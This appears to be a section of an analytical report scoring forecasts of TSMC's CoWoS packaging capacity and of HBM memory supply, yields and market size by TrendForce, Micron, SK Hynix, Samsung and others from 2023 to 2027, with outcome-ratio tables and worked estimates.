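TSMC built 1.29 times as much CoWoS capacity as it had planned for the end of 2024. Assuming the plan matched its forecast of demand, there would still have been a shortage if demand was more than 1.29 times that forecast.

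TSMC's revenue forecasts suggest that it underestimated demand. In July 2023, processors for AI servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and TSMC expected revenue from them to grow by nearly 50% a year for five years. In April 2024, it expected that revenue to more than double in 2024 alone. That is at least 1.33 times what one year of 50% growth would have produced, slightly more than the ratio for supply. The comparison is rough because prices and product mix also affect revenue. Revenue excludes orders that TSMC couldn't fill because of the shortage, so the true ratio for demand was probably higher.

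The forecast of AI's share of revenue went out of date even faster. In July 2023 TSMC expected that share to reach the "low teens" in five years. Nine months later, it expected the share to reach that level in 2024. The earlier forecast was also inconsistent with TSMC's own growth forecasts. TSMC expected AI revenue to grow 50% a year for five years, which would multiply it by 7.6, and total revenue to grow 15–20% a year, which would multiply it by 2.0 to 2.5. Together, these rates would raise AI's share from 6% to 18–23%.

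On TSMC's July 2023 call, Liu said that nobody should extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI, and that the company could not predict whether demand would continue or flatten out the following year. TSMC's demand model started from the share of data-centre processors that would be AI processors, and the company had not yet fitted it to real data. The rest of the business was shrinking, and TSMC had just cut its 2023 revenue forecast to a fall of about 10%.

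TSMC's two errors were also connected. When customers ask for more capacity, TSMC orders more machines, so its earlier capacity plans turn out too low. But the machines take months to arrive, and customers can ask for more again in the meantime.

TSMC also discounts what customers ask for. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed each customer's figure, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks whether data centres will be ready for the chips. In October it sent its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Discounting orders guards against the overbooking that TrendForce described in early 2025, but it makes TSMC build too little when the orders are real.

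Larger packages increase demand for wafers even if customers want no more accelerators, and a forecast of accelerator numbers alone would miss this. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the area of about 858 square millimetres that a lithography machine prints in one exposure. Such a package needs an interposer of roughly 4,300 square millimetres, 1.6 times the 2,700 of the largest CoWoS-S interposer, so the same number of packages takes at least 1.6 times as many wafers. TSMC is developing packages of nine and fourteen reticles.

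### What spending plans reveal about future capacity

TSMC's capital budget gives some indication of its direction. TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, an increase of 15% at the midpoint. Wei attributed the increase mainly to growing demand and secondly to higher equipment prices, so the larger budget will buy less than 15% more equipment.

CoWoS's share is much harder to estimate. In April 2024 TSMC planned to spend about 10% of a $28–32 billion budget, or roughly $3 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. In July 2026 the share was 10–20% of the larger budget, or $6–13 billion, so spending in this category may have grown two- to fourfold. Yu asked for a separate packaging figure, but Wei declined to give one because TSMC moves money to whatever is holding up production, such as testing machines, which had become scarce.

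Plans for new buildings are also hard to convert into wafers per month. In October Wei described an unprecedented expansion, with 13 plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The Taiwanese total combines processor plants and packaging plants. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, partly for packaging, but Wei gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

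Equipment shortages could still slow the expansion. In July Huang said he expected no bottlenecks because TSMC arranges capacity with its suppliers well in advance. In October he repeated that TSMC plans ahead with suppliers, but acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply.

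## TrendForce's forecasts of HBM output

TrendForce also forecasts the supply of HBM, in bits and wafers. In 2023 it greatly underestimated HBM growth for 2024, much as it did with CoWoS. Its later wafer forecasts were close to the capacity memory makers reportedly installed, but Samsung could not turn all of its capacity into memory that Nvidia would buy.

### Three growth rates for 2024

In June 2023, TrendForce predicted that the memory on AI accelerators would grow by nearly 60% that year, to 290 million GB, and by another 30% or more in 2024. On 9 August, TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023) forecast that HBM bit supply would grow by 105% in 2024, based on HBM makers' production plans. In March 2024, Wu put the growth in supply at about 260%.

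These rates imply 1.3, 2.05 and 3.6 times the 2023 figure. The June rate is for demand and the other two are for supply, so the near tripling from 1.3 to 3.6 is not a revision of a single forecast.

The August release allows a fairer comparison with June because it also gives a "sufficiency ratio", the percentage by which supply exceeds demand or falls short of it. TrendForce expected a shortfall of 2.4% in 2023 and a surplus of 0.6% in 2024. The growth in demand that this implies is:

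*2.05 × 0.976 ÷ 1.006 = 1.99*

TrendForce's forecast of demand growth apparently rose from "30% or more" to about 99% in seven weeks. If the August figure covers more kinds of chips, that may explain part of the increase.

The August and March forecasts are both for supply, but they may start from different estimates for 2023, and neither release gives the 2023 supply in gigabytes. If TrendForce's August estimate for 2023 was 100 units, its August forecast for 2024 would be 205 units. The March forecast would be 360 units, or 76% higher, if the 2023 estimate stayed the same. If TrendForce had cut that estimate to 80 units, the March forecast would be 288 units, only 40% higher.

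The time needed to add equipment is a reason to suspect such a revision. According to the August release, makers need 9 to 12 months to receive and test new TSV equipment. Machines ordered in September 2023 would have started work between June and September 2024, too late to add much finished memory that year. So the higher growth rate must have come mostly from something else, such as a lower base, better yields or equipment that TrendForce had not counted in August.

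The supply and demand figures from the spring of 2024 don't fit together well either. In May, TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) put demand growth in 2024 at nearly 200%. If supply had started 2.4% below demand and grown 3.6-fold while demand tripled, 2024 would have ended with a surplus of about 17%. Yet the same release described limited capacity and buyers who accepted higher prices.

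TechInsights' *Memory Market Outlook* allows a rough check of these forecasts. It estimates that HBM demand grew by 150% in 2023 and by over 200% in 2024. The 2024 growth factor was therefore at least 3, which is at least 2.3 times the factor TrendForce forecast in June 2023 and at least 1.5 times the one it forecast in August 2023. TrendForce's May 2024 forecast was about right.

These ratios leave out any error in the forecast for 2023, when TrendForce's "nearly 60%" growth was also well below TechInsights' 150%. TrendForce's June figures imply that demand would grow by a factor of about 2.1 over the two years, while TechInsights' figures imply a factor of at least 7.5. The two firms probably did not count the same memory, so this 3.6-fold gap is too uncertain to use as a score.

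TrendForce's August 2023 forecast of HBM revenue was also too low. It predicted $8.9 billion for 2024, about half of the $18 billion later reported. The revenue error does not show how far off the bit forecast was. TrendForce also had reason to be cautious, as it warned that customers might be overbooking and that HBM makers might then build too much.

### TSV capacity by company

In March 2024, Wu expected Samsung's TSV capacity to reach about 130,000 wpm by the end of the year, and SK Hynix's about 120,000. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that TrendForce forecast 120,000–125,000 for SK Hynix and around 20,000 for Micron. Many brokers had expected 40,000 from Micron, but the company had little experience in forming TSVs.

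By September 2024, TrendForce had lowered its forecast of Samsung's HBM capacity for that December to 120,000 wafers per month. It reported that Samsung planned to reach 170,000 by the end of 2025 and that SK Hynix planned a 25% increase, which would raise its capacity from 120,000–125,000 to 150,000–156,000.

Samsung's own targets had been higher. In October 2024, TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Cut HBM Production Target by 10%* (2024) relayed a report by the Korean outlet ZDNet. According to the report, Samsung had aimed that spring for 140,000–150,000 wpm at the end of 2024 and 200,000 at the end of 2025, but had since cut the 2025 target to 170,000. TrendForce's research arm had published the 170,000 figure two weeks earlier.

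Early reports of the makers' installed capacity in late 2025 differ slightly. In October, TrendForce put SK Hynix's TSV capacity at 150,000 wpm. In December, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cited figures from ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, of 170,000 wpm for Samsung and 160,000–170,000 wpm for SK Hynix. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) cited an ETNews estimate of 40,000–50,000 wpm for Micron in 2025.

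The table also includes two forecasts by the newspaper Commercial Times, which TrendForce relayed in July 2024.

| Maker and date | Forecast (wpm) | Whose figure | Later figure (wpm) | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, end of 2024 | 130,000 | TrendForce's own, March 2024 | 120,000, TrendForce's projection that September | 0.92 |
| SK Hynix, end of 2024 | 120,000–125,000 | TrendForce's own, March 2024 | About 120,000, if the 150,000 of 2025 includes the planned 25% rise | 0.96–1.00 |
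| Micron, end of 2024 | 20,000 | TrendForce's own, March 2024 | 25,000, projected by Commercial Times that July | 1.25 |
| Samsung, end of 2025 | 170,000 | TrendForce's own, September 2024 | 170,000 | 1.00 |
| SK Hynix, end of 2025 | 150,000–156,000 | TrendForce's own, September 2024 | 150,000–170,000 | 0.96–1.13 |
| Micron, end of 2025 | 60,000 | Commercial Times, July 2024 | 40,000–50,000 | 0.67–0.83 |
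| All three, end of 2025 | 540,000 | Commercial Times, July 2024 | 360,000–390,000 | 0.67–0.72 |

The ratios for 2024 are weak evidence, because the later figures are projections or were calculated from a plan. Samsung's ratio of exactly 1 for 2025 may also be unreliable, because ETNews may have repeated Samsung's target. The same may have happened with the CoWoS capacity figure for that date.

The two figures for SK Hynix may both be right. SemiAnalysis explains that the top die of a stack needs no vertical connections. Only 11 of the 12 memory dies in a 12-high stack therefore use TSV capacity, so a maker with 150,000 wpm of TSV capacity could process about 164,000 HBM wafers a month, which is within ETNews's range.

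The newspaper's total of 540,000 wpm was far too high. It implied 480,000 for Samsung and SK Hynix, which reportedly had 320,000–340,000 between them. The relayed estimate overstated the three makers' capacity by 38–50%, while TrendForce's own forecasts for Samsung and SK Hynix had little or no error.

The makers may not have used all of the capacity they installed. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), from TrendForce's memory research site DRAMeXchange, estimates that HBM took 18% of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025. Wu's forecast that 250,000 wpm would be 14% of DRAM capacity implies an industry total of about 1.8 million wpm. Eighteen percent of that is roughly 320,000 wpm, less than the 360,000–390,000 reportedly installed. The comparison is rough because the industry total is for a year earlier and includes other DRAM makers.

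### From installed capacity to sellable memory

Several things determine how much memory a maker can sell from a given TSV capacity:

1. **Wafers processed.** A maker can leave lines idle or return them to ordinary DRAM.
2. **Dies per wafer.** HBM dies keep getting bigger, by around 15% according to Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, so each wafer holds fewer.
3. **Good dies.** In May 2024, TrendForce put the TSV yield of HBM3E, then the newest generation, at only 40–60%. SemiAnalysis considers yield before stacking the bigger problem, partly because the connections have to carry enough power to the top of the stack.
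4. **Good stacks.** One bad die or joint usually ruins the whole stack, including the good dies in it.
5. **Customer approval.** A customer tests the stacks before it buys them in volume, a process called qualification. Until a stack passes, the maker has to sell it to someone else or store it.

Taller stacks have lower yields because each extra die adds another chance of failure. If 99% of bonds succeed, an 8-high stack with eight bonds has a yield of 0.99⁸, or 92%, and a 12-high stack has a yield of 89% (SemiAnalysis gives 87%, which does not follow from its own formula). At 97% per bond, the yields fall to 78% and 69%. Real yields can be lower, since slight unevenness that is harmless over a few layers can add up to a defect higher in the stack.

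The makers also stack dies in different ways, so two makers with equal TSV capacity may produce different amounts of HBM. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a film between the layers and pressed each die into place with heat, which takes longer and puts more stress on the dies. SK Hynix melts the joints of all layers at once, although for 12-high stacks it first presses each layer at a lower temperature. Hsu credits SK Hynix with the best production yield.

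The next table shows two hypothetical makers of 12-high stacks. Each uses all of its 100,000 wpm of TSV capacity. Each wafer holds 600 dies of 2 GB, which is reasonable for SK Hynix's HBM3, whose 16-gigabit die covers about 100 square millimetres according to SemiAnalysis' figures. For simplicity, every die comes from a TSV wafer.

| Memory remaining after each step (million GB a month) | Maker A | Maker B |
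|---|---|---|
| All dies on the wafers | 120 | 120 |
| Good dies (60% for A, 40% for B) | 72 | 48 |
| Good stacks (99% per bond for A, 97% for B) | 64 | 33 |
| Stacks with an approved buyer (all for A, half for B) | 64 | 17 |

Maker A sells almost four times as much memory as Maker B, but a forecast of TSV capacity would be the same for both. Approval is also harder to forecast than yield because it comes all at once, whereas yields usually improve over several quarters. A failed test can keep a maker's newest product out of the largest customer's accelerators until the next attempt.

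Customers have good reason to be strict. According to SemiAnalysis, HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres. TrendForce expected the high price of Nvidia's Blackwell systems to make stability even more important.

### Samsung's wait for Nvidia

In July 2024, TrendForce still expected Samsung to qualify its HBM3E by the middle of the year. That month, Samsung told investors that HBM3E would rise from around 15% of its HBM in the third quarter to 60% in the fourth. Samsung also expected its HBM sales to increase three- to fivefold in the second half of the year. By October, ZDNet's source said Samsung would not discuss further HBM investment until it had confirmed supply to Nvidia.

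Samsung nevertheless started 2025 with a plan to double its HBM bit supply that year, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. But its sales fell in the first quarter, which Samsung (2025) attributed to American export controls and to customers waiting for an improved version of HBM3E. TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) put Samsung's total DRAM revenue at $9.1 billion, down 19% from the previous quarter, and SK Hynix took first place with $9.72 billion.

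The expected approval date kept slipping. In April, Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that industry sources expected Samsung's 12-high HBM3E to pass Nvidia's test in June. After mid-year, TrendForce relayed reports that the memory still had not passed and that Samsung was redesigning the DRAM die. SK Hynix had been mass-producing its 12-high version since September 2024.

According to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM*, Samsung had qualified by October 2025, more than a year later than TrendForce first expected, and its shipments were limited at first. The first expectation may have been for the easier 8-high version, in which case the delay for 12-high stacks was shorter. In December, ETNews reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had about the same capacity but that Samsung's output had lagged because it had struggled to meet Nvidia's demands.

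Samsung is therefore a counterexample to the idea that forecasters always underestimate supply. TrendForce's forecast of 170,000 wafers per month was about right for machine capacity, but converting it into memory output at SK Hynix's yields would have given too high a figure. TrendForce also warned that the expansion depended on customer approval, a condition that can easily get lost when people quote only the number.

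Samsung's later plans suggest how large the gap was. Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (March 2026) reported that the company wanted to supply about three times as much HBM as in 2025, but ETNews had reported that it planned to increase capacity by only 47%. To triple supply, Samsung would have to get about twice as much sellable memory from each unit of capacity. Better yields could provide part of that increase. Samsung's yield for HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, reportedly rose from about 60% to nearly 80% in six months, which alone would raise output by about a third. Most of the rest would have to come from using idle lines and selling to customers that had not been buying.

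### The oversupply that did not come

In the autumn of 2024, some people in the market expected an oversupply of HBM in 2025 because of planned TSV expansions. TrendForce said in September that it was too early to tell, because nobody knew how quickly the makers could raise 12-high yields. It expected any surplus to affect older HBM generations most. In November, TrendForce wrote in *DRAM Output Projection for 2025 Has Undergone Upward Revisions* (2024) that it expected some makers might not fill their HBM lines and would return TSV capacity to ordinary DRAM. It was also pessimistic about DRAM prices for the second half of 2025.

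The first quarter of 2025 seemed to support this view. HBM shipments shrank, according to I-Connect007's summary of TrendForce's findings, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. But demand then recovered. By October, TrendForce expected HBM demand to grow by over 130% for the year (*Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*, 2025). HBM3E prices had risen by 5–10%, the same increase TrendForce reported from early negotiations in May 2024. TrendForce had also raised its estimate of 2025 HBM shipments.

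The May 2024 release forecast that demand would double in 2025, and the later estimate is at least 1.15 times that level. If the two firms measure demand in the same way, TechInsights' projection of 70% growth was further off, with the later estimate at least 1.35 times the projected level.

TrendForce correctly forecast that some HBM capacity would go unused, as Samsung's did, but it was wrong about what would follow, because ordinary DRAM became scarce too and its price rose sharply from the second half of 2025. Poor yields had made a glut less likely. SemiAnalysis pointed out in August 2025 that Samsung's low HBM yields used up wafers that could have made other memory, which tightened the whole DRAM market.

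TrendForce overestimated HBM's share of all DRAM bits in 2025. In September 2024 it forecast 10%, but DRAMeXchange later put the share at about 8% at the end of 2025, or 0.8 times the forecast. The share also depends on how much ordinary DRAM the makers produced, so this does not mean they produced 20% fewer HBM bits than expected.

DRAMeXchange's two shares also show how few bits an HBM wafer provides. At the end of 2025, HBM took 18% of the wafers and supplied 8% of the bits, so an HBM wafer gave about 40% as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer:

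*(8 ÷ 18) ÷ (92 ÷ 82) = 0.40*

Wu's figures from March 2024 had implied 48–59%. The new result may be too low, because finished memory lags behind wafer input. But TechInsights estimates an even worse trade-off of four to one. A forecaster who used the 2024 relationship to convert wafers into bits would probably have overestimated output in 2025.

### HBM4 and the forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In May 2025, TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* forecast HBM shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion GB) in 2026. That October, TrendForce expected demand to grow by over 70% in 2026. The two forecasts roughly agree, since multiplying 290 million GB in 2023 by 3 for 2024, 2.3 for 2025 and 1.7 for 2026 gives 3.4 billion GB.

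TrendForce's outlook for 2026 then changed several times. In February, TrendForce expected growth to slow because of delays to new AI chips and rising inventory, and the gap between supply and demand to narrow. Four months later, its *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) described repeated upward revisions and tight supply.

Production may not grow as much as demand. DRAMeXchange expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise only from about 8% at the end of 2025 to about 9% at the end of 2026. At those shares, HBM output could grow by 70% only if total DRAM output grew by about half, or by at least a third after allowing for rounding. Accelerator makers may instead be using up the inventory that TrendForce described in February.

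In its May 2025 release, TrendForce also expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E by the second half of 2026. Nvidia then raised its speed requirement for HBM4, so all three makers had to change their designs. Nvidia also delayed its Rubin accelerators, which use HBM4, because its older Blackwell products were selling well. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) forecast that mass production would start late in the first quarter or early in the second.

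In February, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) predicted that all three makers would qualify by the second quarter, with Samsung first. The forecast was right about Samsung but wrong about SK Hynix. By June, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), technical problems had pushed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter. TrendForce cut its forecast of SK Hynix's HBM4 shipments "significantly" and raised Samsung's.

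This time it was SK Hynix whose capacity was not producing the expected memory, and it moved some of that capacity to ordinary DRAM. The choice was easier than it would have been a year earlier, because ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported in December that ordinary DDR5 was about as profitable as HBM, and by the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server DDR5 earned more than a wafer of HBM. Because makers can switch between the two, a forecast of HBM bits now also depends on the price of other memory.

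HBM4 has been slower to overtake HBM3E than TrendForce first expected. In August 2026, TrendForce still described HBM3E as dominant for the year. In November, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reported that TrendForce expected HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments in 2027. HBM4 could still take the lead late in 2026, since Samsung reportedly uses half of its HBM wafers for HBM4 and Micron may reach the same share by December. But a forecast of barely half of shipments for all of 2027 suggests a delay of several months to a year.

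The makers' wafer plans for 2026 also look uneven. In December 2025, ETNews reported that Samsung aimed for 250,000 wpm by the end of 2026. Steady growth from 170,000 would give an average of 210,000 for the year. By September, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) relayed industry estimates that put Samsung at about 180,000 wpm in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. Another newspaper reported that Samsung was processing only 150,000 wafers a month for HBM. That figure measures production, not installed capacity, so the installed machines may not be fully used. Micron is expanding faster from a smaller base, to around 100,000 wpm by the end of 2026.

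TrendForce's DRAMeXchange expects HBM to take 30% of the three makers' DRAM wafers and supply 13% of all DRAM bits at the end of 2027. In September, a Samsung executive put the wafer share at nearly 30%. The agreement gives the forecast only limited support, because TrendForce may rely partly on the makers' plans.

In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) predicted that HBM bit shipments would grow by 50–60% in 2027, still less than demand. Nvidia is therefore considering 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones for its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra. With the same number of stacks per accelerator, 8-high stacks would need only two-thirds as many memory dies, so the same supply could fill 50% more accelerators. Shorter stacks also have better yields, which would raise the gain to about 56% if 99% of bonds succeed. TrendForce thinks that Nvidia cares more about memory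 speed than about shipping more units, and in August Nvidia had not yet chosen a stack height.

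## Memory makers' forecasts of the HBM market in dollars

Micron, the smallest of the three HBM makers, regularly forecasts the "total addressable market", the amount that all customers will spend on HBM in a year. Its forecasts for 2025 were slightly too low at first and then accurate. It raised its 2028 forecast by more than half within a year, and rising prices may soon make the new forecast too low as well.

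### Micron's figures for 2025 and later years

In December 2024, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the HBM market at $16 billion for 2024 and over $30 billion for 2025. The company said it had just raised the 2025 figure. Three months later, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) raised it again, to over $35 billion. Micron gave $35 billion on its June call, according to Creative Strategies' *Micron Q3*, and reported the same total at the end of the year.

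| Date | Market in 2025 | Later years | Outcome ratio for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2024 | Over $30 billion | $64 billion in 2028, over $100 billion by 2030 | At most 1.17 |
| 20 March 2025 | Over $35 billion | None given | At most 1.00 |
| June 2025 | $35 billion | None scored | 1.00 |
| September 2025 | None scored | $100 billion in 2030 | None |
| 17 December 2025 | About $35 billion | About $100 billion in 2028 | Used as the outcome |

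Most of the error in Micron's December 2024 forecast came from its estimate of the 2024 market. With two weeks of the year left, Micron estimated $16 billion, but the total was later put at $18 billion, 1.125 times as much. Chinese companies' stockpiling in December 2024, worth an estimated $1.3–1.7 billion, could explain much of the $2 billion difference. Micron expected the market to grow by a factor of 1.88 in 2025, from $16 billion to $30 billion, and it actually grew by a factor of 1.94.

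The 2025 forecasts were also fairly easy to make. By December 2024 Micron had sold all its 2025 HBM output at agreed prices. It did not know its rivals' contracts, but because the year was largely sold out, forecasting the market was closer to adding up orders than to predicting demand.

In December 2024, Micron expected the HBM market to quadruple from $16 billion to $64 billion by 2028. A year later, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) raised the 2028 forecast to around $100 billion, 1.56 times as much. A factor of 1.17 comes from a higher total for 2025, and the remaining factor of 1.34 from faster expected growth after that, about 42% a year instead of 29%.

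Micron seems to have brought its forecast forward within twelve weeks. On its September 2025 call it still expected the HBM market to reach $100 billion in 2030, according to a summary in StatementDog's *美光科技 (MU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In December it changed the date to 2028 and said that customers, because of their plans for AI data centres, had sharply raised their forecasts of the memory they would need.

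Micron could not have expanded its own production nearly as fast as it revised this forecast. Between the two calls, it raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $20 billion, partly for HBM, and moved the expected date of the first wafers at a new Idaho plant from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year. Those changes add some supply by 2028, but hardly enough to explain a market more than 50% larger.

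Micron said on its 2026 calls that it had begun volume shipments of HBM4 by March (MarketBeat, 2026) and had sold over $1 billion of it by June. On 30 September it said that customers had contracted for the vast majority of its 2027 HBM supply at significantly higher prices (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026).

### SK Hynix, Samsung and financial analysts

SK Hynix has projected that HBM demand will grow by 60% a year. That was too low for 2025 in both dollars and bits, though a single year is only a rough test of a long-run rate. The market grew by 94% in dollars, which made it about 1.2 times as large as 60% growth would have. TrendForce estimated that demand in bits grew by more than 130%, which would make it more than 1.4 times as large.

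SK Hynix's 60% and the roughly 40% a year that Micron forecast for 2025 to 2028 could both be right if SK Hynix meant bits and the price per bit fell by about 12% a year. If both rates are in dollars, they conflict, because SK Hynix's would give a market of $143 billion in 2028 instead of about $100 billion.

Samsung planned to double its HBM bits in 2025 and roughly triple its HBM supply in 2026. These plans cover only its own output, and some of that growth would come from winning back customers from other makers.

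Epoch AI cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $36 billion for 2025, a ratio of 0.97. The estimate is so close to Micron's figure that the bank may have relied on the same information.

Analysts' estimates of Micron's HBM sales roughly suggest that the market in 2026 was larger than Micron forecast in December. After Micron's results in March, the average estimate for its fiscal year 2026 (September 2025 to August 2026) rose from $11.7 billion to $13.2 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Assuming Micron had 20–25% of the market, that implies total HBM sales of $53–66 billion over those twelve months. Micron's forecast of 40% growth from $35 billion would give only $49 billion in calendar 2026, even though that period starts four months later.

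### Separating volume from price

Because HBM revenue is volume times price, the outcome ratio for a dollar forecast is a product too:

*ratio in dollars = ratio for volume × ratio for price*

A forecast can have a ratio of 1 even if it got both price and volume wrong, because the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicted a $35 billion market in 2025 but expected an average price of $15 per gigabyte, which implies sales of 2.33 billion GB. If the actual price was $12, sales were 2.92 billion GB, 25% more than the forecast implied. The extra memory would be enough for about two million of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which have 288 GB each.

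Both prices in this example are realistic. S&P Global (2025) reported that in September 2025 analysts estimated Micron's average HBM price at $1.49 "per unit", almost four times that of ordinary DRAM. The unit is probably a gigabit, which makes the price about $12 per gigabyte. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's $12–15 range for the older HBM2e, so the true average for 2025 could well have been higher.

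Splitting the market's growth between 2024 and 2025 into price and volume also requires a price for 2024. TrendForce reported that HBM3E prices rose by 5–10% in 2025. If the average price of all HBM rose by the same percentage to $11.92, the 2024 average was $10.84–11.35. On that assumption, the market grew from about 1.6 billion GB to 2.9 billion GB, as the first row of the table shows. The second row starts from TrendForce's estimate of demand growth instead.

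| Assumption for 2025 | Growth in revenue | Growth in volume | Change in price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price rose as much as HBM3E's | 94% | 77–85% | Up 5–10% |
| Volume grew by 130%, like TrendForce's demand estimate | 94% | 130% | Down 15% |

One result implies that prices rose, and the other that they fell. TrendForce's figure is for demand, which can exceed what makers ship, and its estimate of the 2024 base may exclude some of the memory that Chinese companies stockpiled. Older HBM may also have become cheaper while HBM3E became more expensive. No one has published total shipments in gigabytes for both years, so volume could have grown by anywhere from about 75% to 130%.

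Market totals also don't show who gets the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's HBM use rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. That increase equals about 94% of the whole market's growth, and it happened partly because American export controls cut Chinese purchases. A forecast that Nvidia's supply would double along with the market would have been too low by almost a third. However, the number of accelerators grew more slowly than Nvidia's memory use, because a B300 holds 3.6 times as much memory as the 80 GB version of the H100.

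Converting dollars to wafers adds another uncertainty. Micron said in March 2025 that HBM3E took three times as much silicon per bit as DDR5, and that the ratio would rise with HBM4 and exceed four with HBM4E. If HBM4E sells for the same price per bit as HBM3E, each dollar of sales will require at least a third more wafer capacity.

### When prices drive the growth

Micron does not publish a split between price and volume for HBM alone, but it does for all its DRAM. The changes below compare each quarter with the one before. They come from the December 2025 remarks, Evertiq, and Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

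| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Bits shipped | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2025 | Up 15% | Up over 20% | Down by a low single-digit percentage |
| June–August 2025 | Up 27% | Up by a low-teens percentage | Up by a low double-digit percentage |
| September–November 2025 | Up 20% | Up slightly | Up about 20% |
| June–August 2026 | Up 27% | Up by a mid-single-digit percentage | Up by a high-teens percentage |

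Micron's DRAM revenue grew by 27% in the summer quarters of both 2025 and 2026. About half of the first increase came from higher volume, while most of the second came from higher prices. The 2026 quarter also had an extra week, which made it about 8% longer, so Micron may have shipped slightly fewer bits per week than in the spring even though its revenue hit a record.

HBM prices react more slowly because makers and customers usually agree on them a year ahead. By December 2025, Micron had fixed both price and volume for all its 2026 HBM. This may be why analysts raised their estimates of its fiscal 2026 HBM revenue by only 13% in March, while raising their estimates of its total DRAM revenue by 31%. Contracts for 2027 then reflected the higher DRAM prices of 2026. Micron expects the gap in profitability between ordinary DRAM and HBM to narrow as a result (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년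 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*).

The effect on the 2027 market could be very large. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise by 122% that year, according to a November report, and it forecast in August that bit shipments would grow by 50–60%. If the price forecast is for the average across the year, revenue would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 3.6:

- **Growth of 40% a year from 2025, as Micron forecast:** $69 billion in 2027
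- **TrendForce's growth rates, with no growth at all in 2026:** $117–124 billion
- **TrendForce's growth rates, with 40% growth in 2026:** $163–174 billion

In each of the TrendForce cases, the market passes $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than Micron forecast last December and three years earlier than it forecast in September 2025. On the last line, the outcome ratio for Micron's implied 2027 figure would be about 2.4 or 2.5. About two-thirds of the growth in 2027 would come from price and the rest from volume (measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the two parts add up), so the ratio would not mean that makers had produced more than twice as much HBM as expected. The wafer shortage causing those prices also limits volume.

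Micron's volume forecasts have changed much less. In December 2024 it expected demand for all DRAM bits to grow by a mid-teens percentage in 2025, and a year later it put that growth in the low 20s of percent. Raising the growth rate from 15% to 22% increases the year's total by only 6%. These figures cover all DRAM and so are a poor guide to HBM, but they suggest that a maker's outlook can be much steadier in bits than in dollars.

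### What suppliers gain from a large forecast

A forecast of a large market encourages customers to sign contracts early and also makes Micron more attractive to investors. In June 2026 Micron said the shortage would last beyond 2027, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. By then it had signed 16 long-term agreements, under which customers had promised $22 billion in deposits and other commitments, according to 杨's *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产，机器人或催生下一个超级周期*. By the end of September it had 26 agreements, and the deposits and other commitments had grown to $32 billion.

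Those commitments are also evidence that buyers believe the forecast, since they must pay even if they do not take the memory. The buyers could still be wrong about their own needs, and each may be trying to get ahead of the others.

A supplier has the opposite incentive when it forecasts its own sales for the next quarter. Investors punish a miss within hours, so it is safer to aim low. Micron beat the midpoint of its guidance five quarters in a row from mid-2025:

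| Quarter | Revenue guidance, midpoint | Actual revenue | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | $10.7 billion, before a later update | $11.3 billion | 1.06 |
| September–November 2025 | $12.5 billion | $13.6 billion | 1.09 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | $18.7 billion | $23.9 billion | 1.28 |
| March–May 2026 | $33.5 billion | $41.5 billion | 1.24 |
| June–August 2026 | $50.0 billion | $54.2 billion | 1.08 |

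The geometric mean is 1.15, for forecasts made only about three months ahead. Caution alone does not explain this, because in the two quarters before the spring of 2025, when parts of the memory market were weak, Micron's revenue was at the midpoint of its guidance in the first quarter and within the range in the second. The biggest misses came when prices were rising fastest, so Micron was probably surprised by prices too.

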